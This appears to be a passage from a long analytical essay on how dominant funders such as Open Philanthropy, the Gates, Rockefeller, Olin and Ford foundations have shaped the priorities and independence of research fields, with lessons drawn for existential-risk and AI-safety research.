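Then Good Ventures partly reversed itself. In October 2025 Open Philanthropy reported that the foundation was again open to supporting work on digital minds. Good Ventures would also consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, and some research on humanity's long-run future, case by case. Open Philanthropy did not consider this a huge change, given how much it now worked with other donors. The update did not mention wild animals or invertebrates.

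The item about right-of-centre policy matters for Habryka's credibility. He had said that Open Philanthropy was very reluctant to fund anything associated with the American right. Those who disputed this could point to earlier grants to the Niskanen Center, a think tank with libertarian roots, and in 2021 to a criminal-justice programme at the American Conservative Union. Those grants show that the foundation had no rule against such funding in earlier years. But it became open to "a wider range" of this work in 2025, so it had presumably been considering a narrower range before. This suggests that Habryka was at least partly right about the period in between.

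### Leaving when nobody else is there

Donors are entitled to stop funding a field. Moskovitz and Tuna had no duty to keep paying for insect research that didn't persuade them, and foundations would be much slower to enter a field if they were forbidden to leave it. A departure can still do damage, and how much depends mostly on who else is funding the work.

If a donor who supplies a share *s* of a field's money leaves, the remaining funders must multiply their giving by 1 / (1 − *s*) to make up the loss. If the donor supplied a tenth of the money, the others would have to give 11% more, which might be easy to arrange. MacArthur supplied between a third and a half of its field's money, so replacing it meant giving 1.5 to 2 times as much. Coefficient supplied about 72% of the AI-safety grants counted for 2025, so if it left, everyone else would have to give about 3.6 times as much.

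Moskovitz made a similar point in his own defence, writing that "my apparent power comes from not having alternate funding sources", and not from any formal control over Open Philanthropy. He offered to leave its board or to enlarge it so that his vote counted for less. His defence is partly fair, but a donor can help create that shortage of alternatives. Habryka said he had spent years on projects meant to bring in more funders, including Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and a scheme called Lightspeed Grants, and that Open Philanthropy had declined to support them and discouraged him from working on them. Another participant thought it natural for Tallinn to pay for his own grantmaking, since money from Open Philanthropy would hardly have made it more independent. Moskovitz said he was sorry if staff had dissuaded Habryka, and accepted a good deal of responsibility for the lost time.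 He added that when FTX appeared, the field had seemed to be finally getting several large funders.

He also argued that leaving could help. He had seen the movement become less appealing to other donors while he paid for nearly everything, and he thought the two were connected. Donors have little reason to contribute if they expect someone else will always pay. The return of funding for digital minds gives this some support, since other donors organised themselves after Good Ventures left. The nuclear field gives it less support, because no funder of comparable size replaced MacArthur after it left.

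A departing donor can reduce the harm by giving notice and withdrawing gradually. One reader of the 2024 announcement compared it to a mass layoff, for which American law requires more notice than for a single dismissal because many people will be looking for the same kind of job at once. A donor whose earlier grants encouraged an organisation to expand has a similar reason to leave slowly. Berger apologised to grantees for the surprise and called such heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk.

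Several readers asked for a list of what Good Ventures was dropping, so that smaller donors would know where their money was needed. Berger invited other funders interested in digital minds to get in touch, but the announcement did not name the animal-welfare areas being dropped. Moskovitz preferred to give fewer details because, in his experience, each one gave critics something new to attack.

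## What large foundations did to priorities in global health

In 2025, Bill Gates announced that the Gates Foundation would spend $200 billion over 20 years and then close, which gives its grantees far more notice than MacArthur and Good Ventures gave the people they stopped funding. The foundation lists its grants on its website, so researchers can count them, and its role in global health is the best-documented case of a private donor setting a field's priorities.

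### The foundation and the agency it funds

The Gates Foundation's board approved a record budget of $9 billion for 2026 (Fortune, 2026). About 70% of that, or $6.3 billion, goes to global health, according to DevelopmentAid's *Gates Foundation sets $9 billion annual budget before 2045 closure*. The World Health Organization (WHO) has $4.2 billion for 2026 and 2027 together, according to CIDRAP's *WHO too reliant on funding from donor organizations, paper argues*. That is $2.1 billion a year, a third of what the foundation spends on global health. Undark (2025) gives the WHO's two-year budget as $6.2 billion, probably because that total includes polio and emergencies. By that figure, the foundation spends about twice as much as the WHO. In 2007 the WHO still had the larger budget, about $1.65 billion against the foundation's $1.22 billion for global health.

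The foundation is small compared with a big public research agency. The US National Institutes of Health spends more than $40 billion a year, but mostly on diseases that Americans get. In the late 1990s the world spent only $84 million a year on malaria research, so a donor could come to dominate the field with a tiny fraction of the NIH's budget. Work on engineered pandemics, a small part of biosecurity, has depended on one donor in the same way.

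Donors also influence the WHO by earmarking, or tying gifts to purposes they choose. If a donor gives $10 million for polio, the WHO can't spend it on diabetes. Member countries' dues come without such conditions, and in the early 1970s they supplied 75% of the WHO's revenue. Voluntary gifts now supply about 90%, and donors earmark roughly 90% of those, so they decide in advance how the WHO will use about 81% of its money. Most of these donors are governments, but the Gates Foundation supplied 9.5% of the WHO's revenue from 2010 to 2023, second only to the United States.

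### The malaria memo

In late 2007 Arata Kochi, who ran the WHO's malaria programme, sent the director-general a memo criticising the Gates Foundation, which The New York Times obtained. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *United Nations Health Official Criticizes Gates Foundation* (2008), he wrote that many leading malaria scientists were "locked up in a 'cartel'" because the foundation had linked each one's funding to that of the others. *Lessons Learned From Successful Papanicolaou Cytology Cervical Cancer Prevention*, which raises similar worries about a Gates-funded alliance on cervical cancer, quotes the result he expected: "each has a vested interest to safeguard the work of the others." Kochi feared that independent review would become difficult and that the foundation would push the WHO into recommending the research it favoured.

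If Kochi was right, a long list of reviewers would have been less reassuring than it looked. By the formula for correlated errors, ten reviewers whose errors have a correlation of 0.3 provide about as much information as 2.7 independent ones.

Tadataka Yamada, who ran the foundation's global health programme, replied, "We encourage a lot of external review." The WHO's spokeswoman said the memo represented one department's view, not the organisation's. Amir Attaran, a health-policy expert at the University of Ottawa, sided with Kochi and said the foundation's malaria chief intimidated scientists.

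The memo grew out of a dispute over giving babies a course of a malaria drug at their routine vaccinations, whether or not they were ill. A trial published in 2001 found that this prevented 59% of malaria cases. The Gates Foundation then committed $28 million over five years to research on the method (*Funding Commitment to Accelerate Malaria Research*, 2003). The researchers formed a consortium, and in their proposal to the foundation they scheduled a WHO recommendation for 2006.

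D'Souza and Parkhurst (2018), in *When “Good Evidence” Is Not Enough*, reconstructed what happened from documents and 29 interviews. A WHO expert group recommended the treatment in October 2006. In early 2007 the remaining trials reported previously unknown severe adverse reactions, so the WHO cancelled its final review, and in October the experts withdrew their recommendation. The foundation had meanwhile commissioned its own review from the US Institute of Medicine, which called the treatment "worthy of further investment" in July 2008. The WHO's experts endorsed it in April 2009. Across all the trials, it prevented 30% of cases, about half the share prevented in the first trial.

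Kochi seems to have been right about the pressure. One interviewee remembered that some researchers and foundation staff were aggressive, and that the WHO responded aggressively. But the supposed cartel didn't get its way for three years, and interviewees doubted that the foundation's own review had changed the WHO's decision. The researchers also had a reasonable case. GiveWell later found strong evidence that the treatment prevents malaria, so people may have died because of the delay, although waiting was sensible while nobody understood the adverse reactions.

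Kochi was not always careful with evidence himself. GiveWell's *Malaria "success story" questioned* (2009) passes on a complaint that he had rushed to the press with a dubious report of 50–60% falls in child deaths in three African countries. Bill and Melinda Gates kept repeating the numbers after others had discredited them.

The foundation also paid for many studies of a second malaria treatment, in which health workers give children under five a monthly course of drugs during the malaria season. The WHO recommended it in 2012, six years after the first trial, with little conflict. The trials had consistent results (the treatment prevented 75% of cases on average), and the researchers had not formed a consortium to win a recommendation by a set date. This suggests that the trouble with the infant treatment came less from Gates money than from a grant that assumed what the research would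 find. However, the foundation had also paid for the reforms that created the new WHO committee that approved the second treatment. A field that one donor had thoroughly captured would also have little conflict, so the lack of conflict is weaker evidence than the size and consistency of the results.

### Counting the grants

*The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation's grant-making programme for global health* (McCoy, Kembhavi and colleagues, The Lancet, 2009) was the first thorough count of the foundation's global health grants. It covered 1,094 grants worth $8.95 billion, made between 1998 and 2007. Twenty organisations received 65% of the money. International bodies received 40% of the total, and of the rest, 82% went to recipients in the United States and 5% to those in low- and middle-income countries. Only 12 of the 231 university grants went to universities in low- and middle-income countries.

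PATH, a non-profit which, like the foundation, is based in Seattle, received $949 million, and its annual spending grew from under $20 million to over $150 million in a decade. McCoy and colleagues wondered whether such organisations were independent grantees or agents of the foundation. They also thought the foundation seemed to choose grants largely through personal networks. *Bill Gates is opening windows on world health*, an earlier report in The Scientist, describes three experts making the key recommendations on about $550 million a year. This is close to Karnofsky's ideal of having as few decision-makers as possible.

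Malaria researchers with large Gates grants replied in *Global health and the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation* that McCoy and colleagues had made a serious mistake by counting only the first recipient of each grant. They had an interest in saying so, but their criticism had some merit. Two of the three largest recipients, the vaccine alliance Gavi and the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, pass much of their money on to poor countries, as McCoy and colleagues had acknowledged. Still, an American university that chooses its African partners has more control over the research than the partners do, even if most of the money ends up in Africa.

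Researchers at Queen Mary University of London have since counted the foundation's grants to the WHO. The foundation made 640 from 2000 to 2024, worth $5.5 billion in total, according to BMJ Group's *World Health Organization’s priorities shaped by its reliance on grants* and CIDRAP.

| Purpose | Amount | Share of the $5.5 billion |
|---|---|---|
| All infectious diseases | $4.5 billion | 82% |
| Polio | $3.2 billion | 58% |
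| Vaccine programmes and related projects | $2.9 billion | 53% |
| Mosquito-borne diseases, mostly malaria | $297 million | 5.4% |
| Sexually transmitted infections, mostly HIV | $240 million | 4.4% |
| Nutrition | $71 million | 1.3% |
| Cervical cancer | $59 million | 1.1% |
| Smoking | $52 million | 0.9% |
| Strengthening health systems | $37 million | 0.7% |
| Water and sanitation | $12 million | 0.2% |

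Non-communicable diseases, such as heart disease and cancer, cause 74% of deaths worldwide, but the researchers estimated that these diseases received less than 1% of the grants. The share depends slightly on definitions, but including all the money for cervical cancer and smoking would raise it only to about 3%.

The researchers blamed member states more than the foundation. They argued that member states had failed for four decades to raise their dues in line with the WHO's needs, which left it reliant on whatever donors wanted to fund. If the foundation pays for polio and someone else pays for clinics, the WHO can still do both. But a subject that no large donor cares about becomes what the researchers call a "pocket of poverty" in the budget.

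### Is the burden of disease the right yardstick?

A 2009 editorial in The Lancet urged the foundation to match its grants more closely to the global burden of disease. The mismatch was large, and not only at the foundation. McCoy and colleagues cite a study of four big funders, including the foundation, that spent $1,029 per death on HIV/AIDS in 2005 and $3.21 per death on non-communicable diseases. *One step forward, one step sideways?* reports figures by Jeremy Shiffman showing that between 1996 and 2003 donors spent almost $2,500 on polio for each year of healthy life lost to it, compared with $0.58 for acute respiratory infections.

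A donor who wants to do the most good should consider how much another dollar would achieve, rather than simply allocating money in proportion to the burden of disease. That depends on what works and on what others already fund. Governments and drug companies, for example, spend enormous sums on heart disease because rich people get it. The Gates Foundation made this argument in its *Strategy Overview* (2011), where it said it concentrated on problems of the poor that received too little attention and money.

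The argument works better for malaria than for heart disease in poor countries, which receives little of that money. Non-communicable diseases made up only 1.84% of the foundation's health funding in 2019. Yet that was about 10% of all the funding for these diseases that *An analysis of policy and funding priorities of global actors* covers, and no other funder in the review provided a larger share. Critics who look only at how the foundation divided its own money would see that it neglected these diseases, but miss that it was also their most important supporter in the review.

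Dividing spending by current illness also makes a prevention programme look more wasteful the better it works. Air Quality News' *Are donations distracting the World Health Organization from real priorities?* compares the $3.2 billion with 12 polio cases worldwide in 2023. There were so few cases because people had spent decades preventing them, and the virus would spread again if vaccination stopped. The measure cannot be applied to human extinction at all, since extinction has not yet killed anyone and researchers have only estimates of its probability.

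### What the money achieved

The polio campaign has spared about 20 million people from paralysis since 1988 and reduced the disease by 99%, according to *Polio‐philanthropy in Africa*. The foundation deserves only part of the credit, because cases had already fallen by about 99% when it took its present form in 2000. Its money has mostly gone towards the last 1%, the hardest part. *Leveraging global investments for polio eradication to strengthen health systems’ resilience* reports that the foundation was paying about 35% of the campaign's budget by 2020.

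The case for Gavi is stronger, because the foundation helped to create it and in 1999 pledged $750 million to buy vaccines. Gavi says it has since helped to immunise more than a billion children. By United Nations estimates, annual deaths of children under five fell from about 10 million in 2000 to about 5 million in 2022. Economic growth, governments and other donors all contributed, and nobody can say exactly how many lives the foundation saved, but even a twentieth of the decline would be 250,000 children a year.

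Malaria research roughly tripled after 2000 with the foundation's help. In 2005 the foundation gave PATH $108 million for trials of the RTS,S vaccine, which the WHO recommended for children in 2021. The foundation also helped establish the Global Fund, which supported HIV treatment for 25 million people in 2023, according to *Global partnerships in combating tropical diseases*.

Rich governments had done little about several of these diseases before the foundation arrived. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *The Gates Foundation’s First 25 Years*, Gates recalls being "stunned how little" was going into helping poor countries with HIV, diarrhoea and pneumonia. Existential-risk donors also defend their funding by pointing to neglect, but in global health there are millions of survivors to support that defence. It still doesn't address Kochi's objection, because the foundation could have spent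 the same money on malaria and left the review of its grantees' work to people it didn't fund.

### Governments leave

The aid cuts of 2025 and 2026 made global health more dependent on the foundation, although a spokesperson had told CIDRAP that it hoped its share of the WHO's funding would shrink further as governments paid more. The United States then left the WHO, and OncoDaily's *Who Will Lead the World’s Health Agency Next?* puts the resulting budget gap at $640 million. The foundation's grants to the WHO in 2025 totalled $258.6 million, according to Devex's *WHO’s next leader might need to be a unicorn*.

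A donor's share of a budget grows when another donor leaves, even if it gives no more than before. If one donor supplies 9.5% of a budget and another, supplying 15%, departs, the first donor's share becomes 9.5/85, or 11.2%. Coefficient Giving's share of AI-safety funding would grow in the same way if a smaller funder closed.

The Gates Foundation can't fill the gap left by government cuts, and its leaders say so. It plans to spend $9 billion a year for the next five years whatever the markets do, and more after that, according to Fortune's *Gates Foundation doubles down on foreign aid as U.S. government largely withdraws* (2026). If it spends exactly the $200 billion it promised, it will have $155 billion for the last 15 years, or about $10.3 billion a year. In September 2026 it committed at least $1 billion over two years to AI tools for health workers, farmers and teachers. Bishop's *Gates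 Foundation bets $1B on AI to boost global health* (2026) reports that the foundation's chief executive, Mark Suzman, said efficiencies from AI could not replace the billions that governments had cut.

Even the search for other donors partly depends on the Gates Foundation. Undark describes a project that matches donors with programmes the US government dropped, and the think tank that hosts it receives money from the foundation. The foundation says child deaths were set to rise in 2025 for the first time this century, so a grantee that disliked its priorities would have struggled to argue that the foundation should spend less.

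The Gates Foundation's 2045 closing date leaves almost two decades to prepare. WHO members had already agreed in 2022 to raise their dues to half of the WHO's core budget by 2030–31, from 16% in 2020–21. If they do, the WHO will be able to choose more of its own priorities well before the foundation closes.

### Calls, boards and measurements

The foundation has shaped priorities in at least three ways, and only some of them have close equivalents in existential-risk research.

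A large foundation can decide what to ask researchers for. At a conference the Gates Foundation convened in 2007, Melinda Gates called for the eradication of malaria. The foundation then put much more emphasis on a vaccine that would stop mosquitoes from spreading the disease, according to KFF's *Seattle Times Examines How Gates Foundation’s Goal To Eradicate Malaria Is Affecting*. People who received it could still catch malaria, but mosquitoes that bit them couldn't infect anyone else. Such a vaccine is a poor way to protect one child but may be an excellent way to eradicate malaria, so the choice of goal changed which research looked useful. Kochi would have preferred to spend the money on mosquito nets, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Elimination of Malaria May Not Be Feasible, Experts Warn* (2008).

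Donors do this in existential-risk research too, probably with more effect because researchers there have fewer other funders to apply to. Malaria research also had the WHO, which got less than a tenth of its money from the foundation and could therefore refuse for three years. No equivalent body decides whether existential-risk findings are ready for governments to use.

Seats on governing boards are a second source of influence. Shipton (2025) studied 73 health partnerships in *The landscape of public-private partnerships in global health governance* and found that the foundation had seats on the boards of 19. Representatives of high-income countries held 69% of all board seats. Under the foundation's conflict-of-interest policy, described in *Global Health Philanthropy and Institutional Relationships*, employees on a grantee's board are told to disclose the position and stay out of decisions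 about the grant. This addresses favouritism but not influence over other donors' money. The Global Fund invests more than $5 billion a year, mostly from governments, so its board members help to direct far more than their own organisations contribute.

Existential-risk donors have sat on boards as well. Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board in 2017 as part of a $30 million grant from Open Philanthropy. But the field has no equivalent of the Global Fund, and governments have put little money into independent research that a donor could help direct. So a donor on the board of a small institute mostly influences how it spends the donor's own grant.

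The foundation also pays the people who measure success. In 2007 it gave the University of Washington $105 million over ten years to create what became the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, whose estimates of causes of death are among the most widely used in the world. Critics who compare the foundation's grants with the burden of disease may well be using numbers it paid for. Those numbers don't make its priorities look good, since the institute attributes most deaths to non-communicable diseases, on which the foundation spends little. The foundation's influence may instead lie in the choice of measure. If everyone judges health programmes by deaths and illness averted, a vaccine will look better than a competent health ministry, because its effects are easier to count.

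The closest equivalent in existential-risk research is probably the Forecasting Research Institute, which Open Philanthropy funded after the institute's forecasters had cast doubt on the donor's view of AI. So in both fields a donor has paid for numbers that made its own priorities look questionable. Outsiders can check estimates of child deaths against death registers, household surveys and WHO figures, but they have no such check on a forecast of human extinction.

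## Academic fields built by foundations

The Gates Foundation joined a field that already had health ministries, medical schools and a United Nations agency. Existential-risk research had very few institutions before its donors arrived, so its closer precedents are academic fields that foundations started or greatly enlarged. The founding donor left some of these fields decades ago, and their later history shows how the researchers managed.

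### Molecular biology

In 1932 the Rockefeller Foundation hired Warren Weaver, who had trained in mathematics and physics, to run its natural sciences division. Weaver thought biology would advance fastest if biologists adopted the instruments and standards of physics and chemistry. His programme ran from 1933 to 1951, according to the Rockefeller Archive Center, and in 1938 he coined the name "molecular biology" for it.

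The foundation had previously avoided choosing research projects. In *The Management of Science*, Kohler describes trustees who feared that funding anything more specific than buildings and endowments would look like dictating to scientists. From 1923 to 1929, one Rockefeller board gave the natural sciences $16 million, but only 1.6% of that paid directly for research. Weaver instead picked the fields, looked for suitable scientists and gave them "project grants" of about $6,700 a year, usually for three years. By the end of 1934 he had chosen 39 projects, which at that average would have cost about $260,000 a year. One grant went to a Copenhagen group, including Niels Bohr, that used radioactive isotopes to study living things. In Sweden, The Svedberg developed the ultracentrifuge, which separates large molecules by spinning them very fast.

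The foundation could easily have backed something else. Weaver's predecessor, a plant physiologist, wanted to fund the science behind farming and forestry, but resigned within a year. Weaver had hoped to fund earth science as well as biology, but the trustees dropped it. He presented the biology to them in language that now reads badly, asking whether genetics might let people "breed, in the future, superior men".

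The trustees reviewed the programme in 1934. Raymond Fosdick, who led the review and later became the foundation's president, asked a group of scientists for their opinion. The group's chairman, Simon Flexner, ran the Rockefeller Institute for Medical Research, where scientists chose their own problems. Flexner argued that a plan like Weaver's would close off some research and tempt scientists into other work for the grants. He also doubted that physicists should be directing biology. The biochemist Henry Dakin asked for "less plan", and the physiologist William Howell wanted the foundation to set long-range goals and endow a few strong institutions to pursue them.

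Fosdick wrote privately that he had got "very little" from these reports, since the foundation had settled the question of planned research in 1928. He did take the danger seriously, and warned the trustees that money brought "power to establish trends and styles of intellectual endeavour". But he mostly urged the officers to use tact and good judgement, and they came out of the review with more control than before. Asking for criticism in 1934 evidently did not oblige the foundation to act on it, and the same was true of Open Philanthropy when it ran its AI contest.

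Historians disagree about how much Weaver changed. Kohler thinks he redirected several disciplines, above all biochemistry. Few of his biochemistry grants went to conventional biochemists, and the discipline's older American leaders got almost nothing. By the late 1930s a new generation knew how to use isotopes and ultracentrifuges, and many of them came from Weaver's programme. This is close to the selection effect in Holman and Bruner's model, except that the favoured methods turned out to be good. Weaver himself was more modest in 1936, admitting that a considerable part of the money had only added to the quantity of research, though he thought some important work would not have happened without it.

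Kay (1993), in *The Molecular Vision Of Life*, describes a larger and more political role for the foundation and its scientists. She connects the programme to the foundation's earlier interest in "social control", and argues that the Americans who shaped molecular biology laid the groundwork for genetic engineering and the human genome projects.

Pnina Abir-Am had challenged this kind of account in 1982, and four historians published replies. According to García Deister's *La centralidad de la Fundación Rockefeller en el desarrollo de la biología* (2011), Abir-Am accepted that the Rockefeller Foundation had helped molecular methods spread through biology, but denied that this made the foundation important to the discipline that emerged in the 1960s. Steady funding during a change does not necessarily cause it. García Deister adds that historians often start from a famous success, such as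 the 1961 discovery of how bacteria switch genes on and off, and treat it as the answer to a question the foundation had been asking all along.

Part of this dispute is about what "molecular biology" means. Olby (1990), in *The Molecular Revolution in Biology*, separates Weaver's broad programme of applying new instruments to living things from the narrower study of genetic information that followed the discovery of DNA's structure in 1953. Weaver clearly shaped the broad programme, but his link to the study of genetic information is looser, since Francis Crick worked in a laboratory of Britain's Medical Research Council, a government body. Still, William Astbury, one of the scientists Weaver favoured, ran the laboratory that took the first X-ray photographs of nucleic acids. On this evidence, Weaver seems to have found an existing ambition among biologists, chosen who would pursue it and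 given them better tools.

By the 1950s governments and companies were spending far more on molecular biology, and Weaver planned the foundation's move into agriculture. The Archive Center, which the Rockefeller philanthropies set up, presents this shift as a result of success. Abir-Am (2010) argues in *The Rockefeller Foundation and the Post-WW2 Transnational Ecology of Science Policy* that the foundation failed to adapt to post-war science policy and eventually gave up on it. On either account, the scientists could apply elsewhere for funding. In 1968 a group of British experts asked the government for more money and new centres for the field. This annoyed biochemists, one of whom called molecular biologists "biochemists practising without a licence".

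### Law and economics

Scholars of law and economics judge legal rules by their costs and benefits. They consider a company negligent if it fails to take a precaution that costs less than the probability of an accident times the damage. For example, the company should install a $100 guard rail that would prevent a 1% chance of a $20,000 injury, because the expected loss is $200.

The standard history of law and economics is Steven Teles's *The Rise of the Conservative Legal Movement*, which Muehlhauser (2017) summarised for Open Philanthropy in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*. The field began at the University of Chicago in the 1940s and 1950s, partly with money from the Volker Fund, a free-market charity. Its leading organiser was Henry Manne, a law professor who founded the first law-school centre for the subject and ran economics courses for other law professors. He also created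 fellowships for economists who wanted a law degree, and 16 of the 33 fellows later took academic posts.

The John M. Olin Foundation learned about law and economics from Henry Manne and was the field's largest funder for decades. Its staff wanted to establish the subject at elite law schools and expected others to follow. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programmes, Olin paid to start eight more between 1986 and 1989, at universities including Stanford, Columbia and Toronto. Olin and other conservative foundations spent at least $4.45 million on the field from 1985 to 1989, or over $9 million in 2017 dollars. Coefficient Giving's grant to Resolution is more than ten times as large.

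Conservative donors also took criticism better than Fosdick had. In 1980 the Scaife Foundation commissioned a report from the lawyer Michael Horowitz, who concluded that most of the donors' other legal projects were failing. He thought the conservative law firms they funded depended too much on local businessmen, who abandoned free-market principles whenever government favours suited them. Several foundations moved money from the work he criticised to the kind he recommended. But Horowitz shared the donors' aims and was telling them how to achieve them, whereas Flexner had told Fosdick that the foundation should not be doing this sort of thing at all.

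Law and economics became mainstream even though its opponents had plenty of support. The Ford Foundation had been funding liberal legal organisations and law-school programmes since the 1950s, and liberals held most of the senior posts in law schools. The field also outlived its main donor, which spent its remaining money and closed in 2005. Its scholars have moved away from the simple price theory of the 1970s and now rely much more on data and take more interest in irrational behaviour.

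### The judges who took Manne's course

In 1976 Manne began teaching economics to federal judges in a two-week, all-expenses-paid course at a beachside hotel. He had written to eleven large companies, stressing what the course might do for antitrust law, and each gave $10,000. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended, including appointees of both parties.

Ash, Chen and Naidu (2026), in *Ideas Have Consequences*, measured what the course did to their decisions. Manne took judges in the order they applied, and for about a decade he had more applicants than places, so the year in which a judge attended depended partly on luck. The study therefore compares each judge before and after the course with colleagues on the same court who had already attended or would attend later. In simplified form, the equation is:

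*Y* = *α*(judge) + *α*(court, year) + *γ* × *Z* + error

*Y* is the outcome, such as a vote against a regulator. The first *α* accounts for the judge's usual tendency and the second for whatever was happening on that court that year. *Z* is 1 after the judge has attended and 0 before, so *γ* is the effect of the course. Suppose a judge voted against regulators in 40% of cases before attending and 60% afterwards, while the judge's colleagues went from 45% to 49%. The estimated effect would be 20 − 4 = 16 percentage points.

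Ash, Chen and Naidu's manuscript of October 2024 covers about 200,000 appeal-court cases and a million criminal sentences, and gives these results:

| Outcome | Change after the course | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in opinions | Up 0.3 standard deviations, or about 0.5 before 1987 | Fades in the long run |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16 to 17 points | Judges may already have been moving this way |
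| Conservative votes in economic cases | Up 5 to 30 points, depending on the method | Experts had coded only 5% of cases |
| Prison sentences | Up 6 points | No clear effect for drug crimes |

The result on regulators is the most important for policy but also requires the most caution. In three of the four main versions of the analysis, judges were already shifting against regulators in the three years before they attended the course. When the analysis allows each judge a separate trend, this earlier shift disappears and the effect of the course remains, but Ash and colleagues could not rule out that judges signed up because their views were already changing. The method also cannot measure long-term effects, because the judges in the comparison group eventually took the course too.

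The study's claims narrowed before *The Quarterly Journal of Economics* published it in February 2026. A 2017 draft by Ash and colleagues reported that economic language spread to judges who had not taken the course but sat with judges who had. The 2024 manuscript found little evidence of such spillovers. The abstract of a later draft said that the course made judges more lenient on antitrust, which was what the companies had paid for. The published abstract omits this claim, and the 2024 manuscript's antitrust estimates, based on only about 100 cases, are mostly too noisy to show whether the course had this effect.

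The manuscript also roughly estimates the total effect. If the course made the judges who attended 5 percentage points more likely to vote conservatively, and 40% of judges attended, it raised the overall rate of conservative votes by 2 points. That rate rose by 20 points between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s, so the course could account for a tenth of the change. This calculation uses the smallest estimate in the table, but it assumes that the effect lasted.

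Fear doesn't explain these results well, because federal judges have their jobs for life and Manne could not promote them. The results also can't simply reflect which judges chose to attend, because the study compares judges with their own earlier decisions. If the estimates are right, the donors changed what independent people thought by paying for good teachers, and perhaps through continued contact afterwards.

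The course taught mainstream economics. Manne invited liberal economists as well as conservatives, but George Priest, who taught on the course, recalled that the liberals got harmless topics such as supply and demand. Existential-risk donors also pay for courses and fellowships, usually for people whose opinions are less settled than a federal judge's. The organizers of an AI-safety course with more good applicants than places could measure its influence in much the same way, by admitting some of the applicants in random order and surveying everyone before the later groups began.

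### Area studies after Ford

After the Second World War the Ford Foundation wanted American universities to produce experts on the Soviet Union, China and other regions that they had mostly neglected. It paid for research centres, language teaching, libraries and several years of fieldwork for doctoral students. The usual figure is about $270 million across 34 universities between 1953 and 1966, far more than Olin ever spent on law schools.

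The best-known dissenters came from inside the field. In 1968 younger scholars who opposed the Vietnam War formed the Committee of Concerned Asian Scholars. They accused senior scholars of letting government and foundation money determine what American experts on China studied and what they kept quiet about. John Fairbank, the Harvard historian who had done most to build the field, answered them in the committee's own journal. Some social scientists complained instead that area specialists knew a great deal about one country but contributed little to general theory.

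Ford began to withdraw in the late 1960s. Congress had promised federal money for this kind of work in the International Education Act of 1966, so Ford had reason to think the government would take over, but Congress never provided the money. A federal programme dating from 1958 kept many centres open, but there were fewer fellowships and the centres had to compete for less money.

Most of the professors kept their jobs, because universities had hired them as historians, political scientists or teachers of languages. Ford's behavioural sciences programme had ended in a similar way in 1957, after about six years. Psychologists and sociologists went back to relying on their own departments and growing federal research budgets, and Ford left behind a residential research centre at Stanford. In both cases the field lost money and some of its distinct identity when the donor left, but most of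 the researchers remained employed.

### Where existential-risk research stands

| | Molecular biology | Law and economics | Area studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of funders | Rockefeller led at first, then governments and industry took over | A few conservative foundations, led by Olin, and some companies | Ford led, with other foundations and the US government |
| University posts | Most grantees worked in existing university laboratories | Law schools hired the scholars | Ordinary departments hired the specialists |
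| Outside test of results | Experiments that other laboratories could repeat | Data can test its predictions, but not its preference for efficiency | Events abroad, which experts could interpret in different ways |
| Rivals with their own money | Biochemists and other biologists | Liberal law professors and groups that Ford funded | The established disciplines |

AI safety has one dominant funder, which makes it more like molecular biology in the 1930s than in the 1950s. But the field of law and economics relied on a small group of like-minded foundations for decades and outlasted the largest of them, because law schools paid its professors. Relying on few funders is much less dangerous to a field when they fund its conferences and other sources cover its salaries.

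Existential-risk research is weakest on this point. Most of its researchers work at non-profits that depend on grants, and a university address has not always helped. Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute closed in 2024 despite its grants from Open Philanthropy. Weaver's grants gave him a good deal of control over what a biochemist did in the laboratory, but a biochemist who lost one would normally still have been a professor. Core support for a non-profit does the reverse: it leaves the director free but everyone's job at risk. (A donor can endow permanent posts, though only by giving up the power to stop paying.)

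Some existential-risk research is easier for outsiders to test than the rest. Other researchers can repeat experiments on AI systems, much as they can in biochemistry. Estimates of the chance of extinction are harder to test than the claims of law and economics, where researchers could at least check the work of judges trained in economics. Ash and colleagues cite research finding that parties were less likely to appeal those judges' antitrust decisions.

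Well-funded rivals to existential-risk research are easiest to find in biosecurity, where governments and large health foundations pay for work on natural outbreaks. In AI, the best-funded skeptics of existential risk work for AI companies or invest in them, so they have a stake in the answer. Scholars who take extinction seriously but reject the field's usual assumptions, as Cremer and Kemp do, have no funder equivalent to the Ford Foundation.

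### What Open Philanthropy took from the precedents

Open Philanthropy studied this history before making most of its AI grants. Muehlhauser, who did the study, chose his cases partly because they resembled research on AI risk as the organisation saw it in mid-2016, and partly because good histories of them existed. His main conclusion was that people have already tried most of the obvious ways to build a field, such as fellowships, conferences, professorships and research centres, and that these often work.

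Philanthropists and other early funders spent about $10 million to $20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% did. Staff at an institute funded by the Kennedy Foundation had written the only textbook available to instructors. Generations of doctors therefore learned ethics in the terms of a few early grantees. The grantees' outlook did not become permanent, however. The early bioethicists were often theologians who distrusted utilitarian reasoning, while many bioethicists today are utilitarians.

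Muehlhauser also found warnings in the history of cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) and molecular nanotechnology (building things atom by atom). Advocates of both had sought publicity before doing much technical work and had been rude about scientists in neighbouring fields, who then shut them out. He also suspected that free-market economics had spread largely because it suited rich people and big companies, so a cause without such natural backers might not be able to copy its methods.

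All this concerns how to make a field grow. Muehlhauser called the change in medical ethics a revolution and noted that people still debate whether it was a good one, but independence from donors is not among his main takeaways. Another study that Open Philanthropy commissioned is more relevant to independence. The historian Ben Soskis found that long-term support from one philanthropist had kept the Center for Global Development, a think tank, from becoming like similar organisations that had to chase short-term government contracts and ended up working like consulting firms. This is good evidence that a single patient donor can free researchers from dependence on other funders, but it gives less guidance on what to do when researchers need independence from that donor.

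Muehlhauser acknowledged that he did most of this work quickly. He wanted to spend less than ten hours on the conservative legal movement, and said his impressions of the other cases were even more likely to be mistaken than those of bioethics.

A longer study would still have had a biased sample, since fields that fail leave few histories. Suppose foundations tried to build 100 fields and 20 succeeded. If historians wrote about 18 of the successes and two of the failures, a reader of all 20 histories would conclude that the obvious methods work 90% of the time, not 20%. The same problem affects any comparison between molecular biology, law and economics, and area studies, because all three survived. Even cryonics and nanotechnology had advocates who persisted for decades and wrote a good deal about themselves. A field whose only donor lost interest after three years would probably have left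 little record beyond a line in an annual report.

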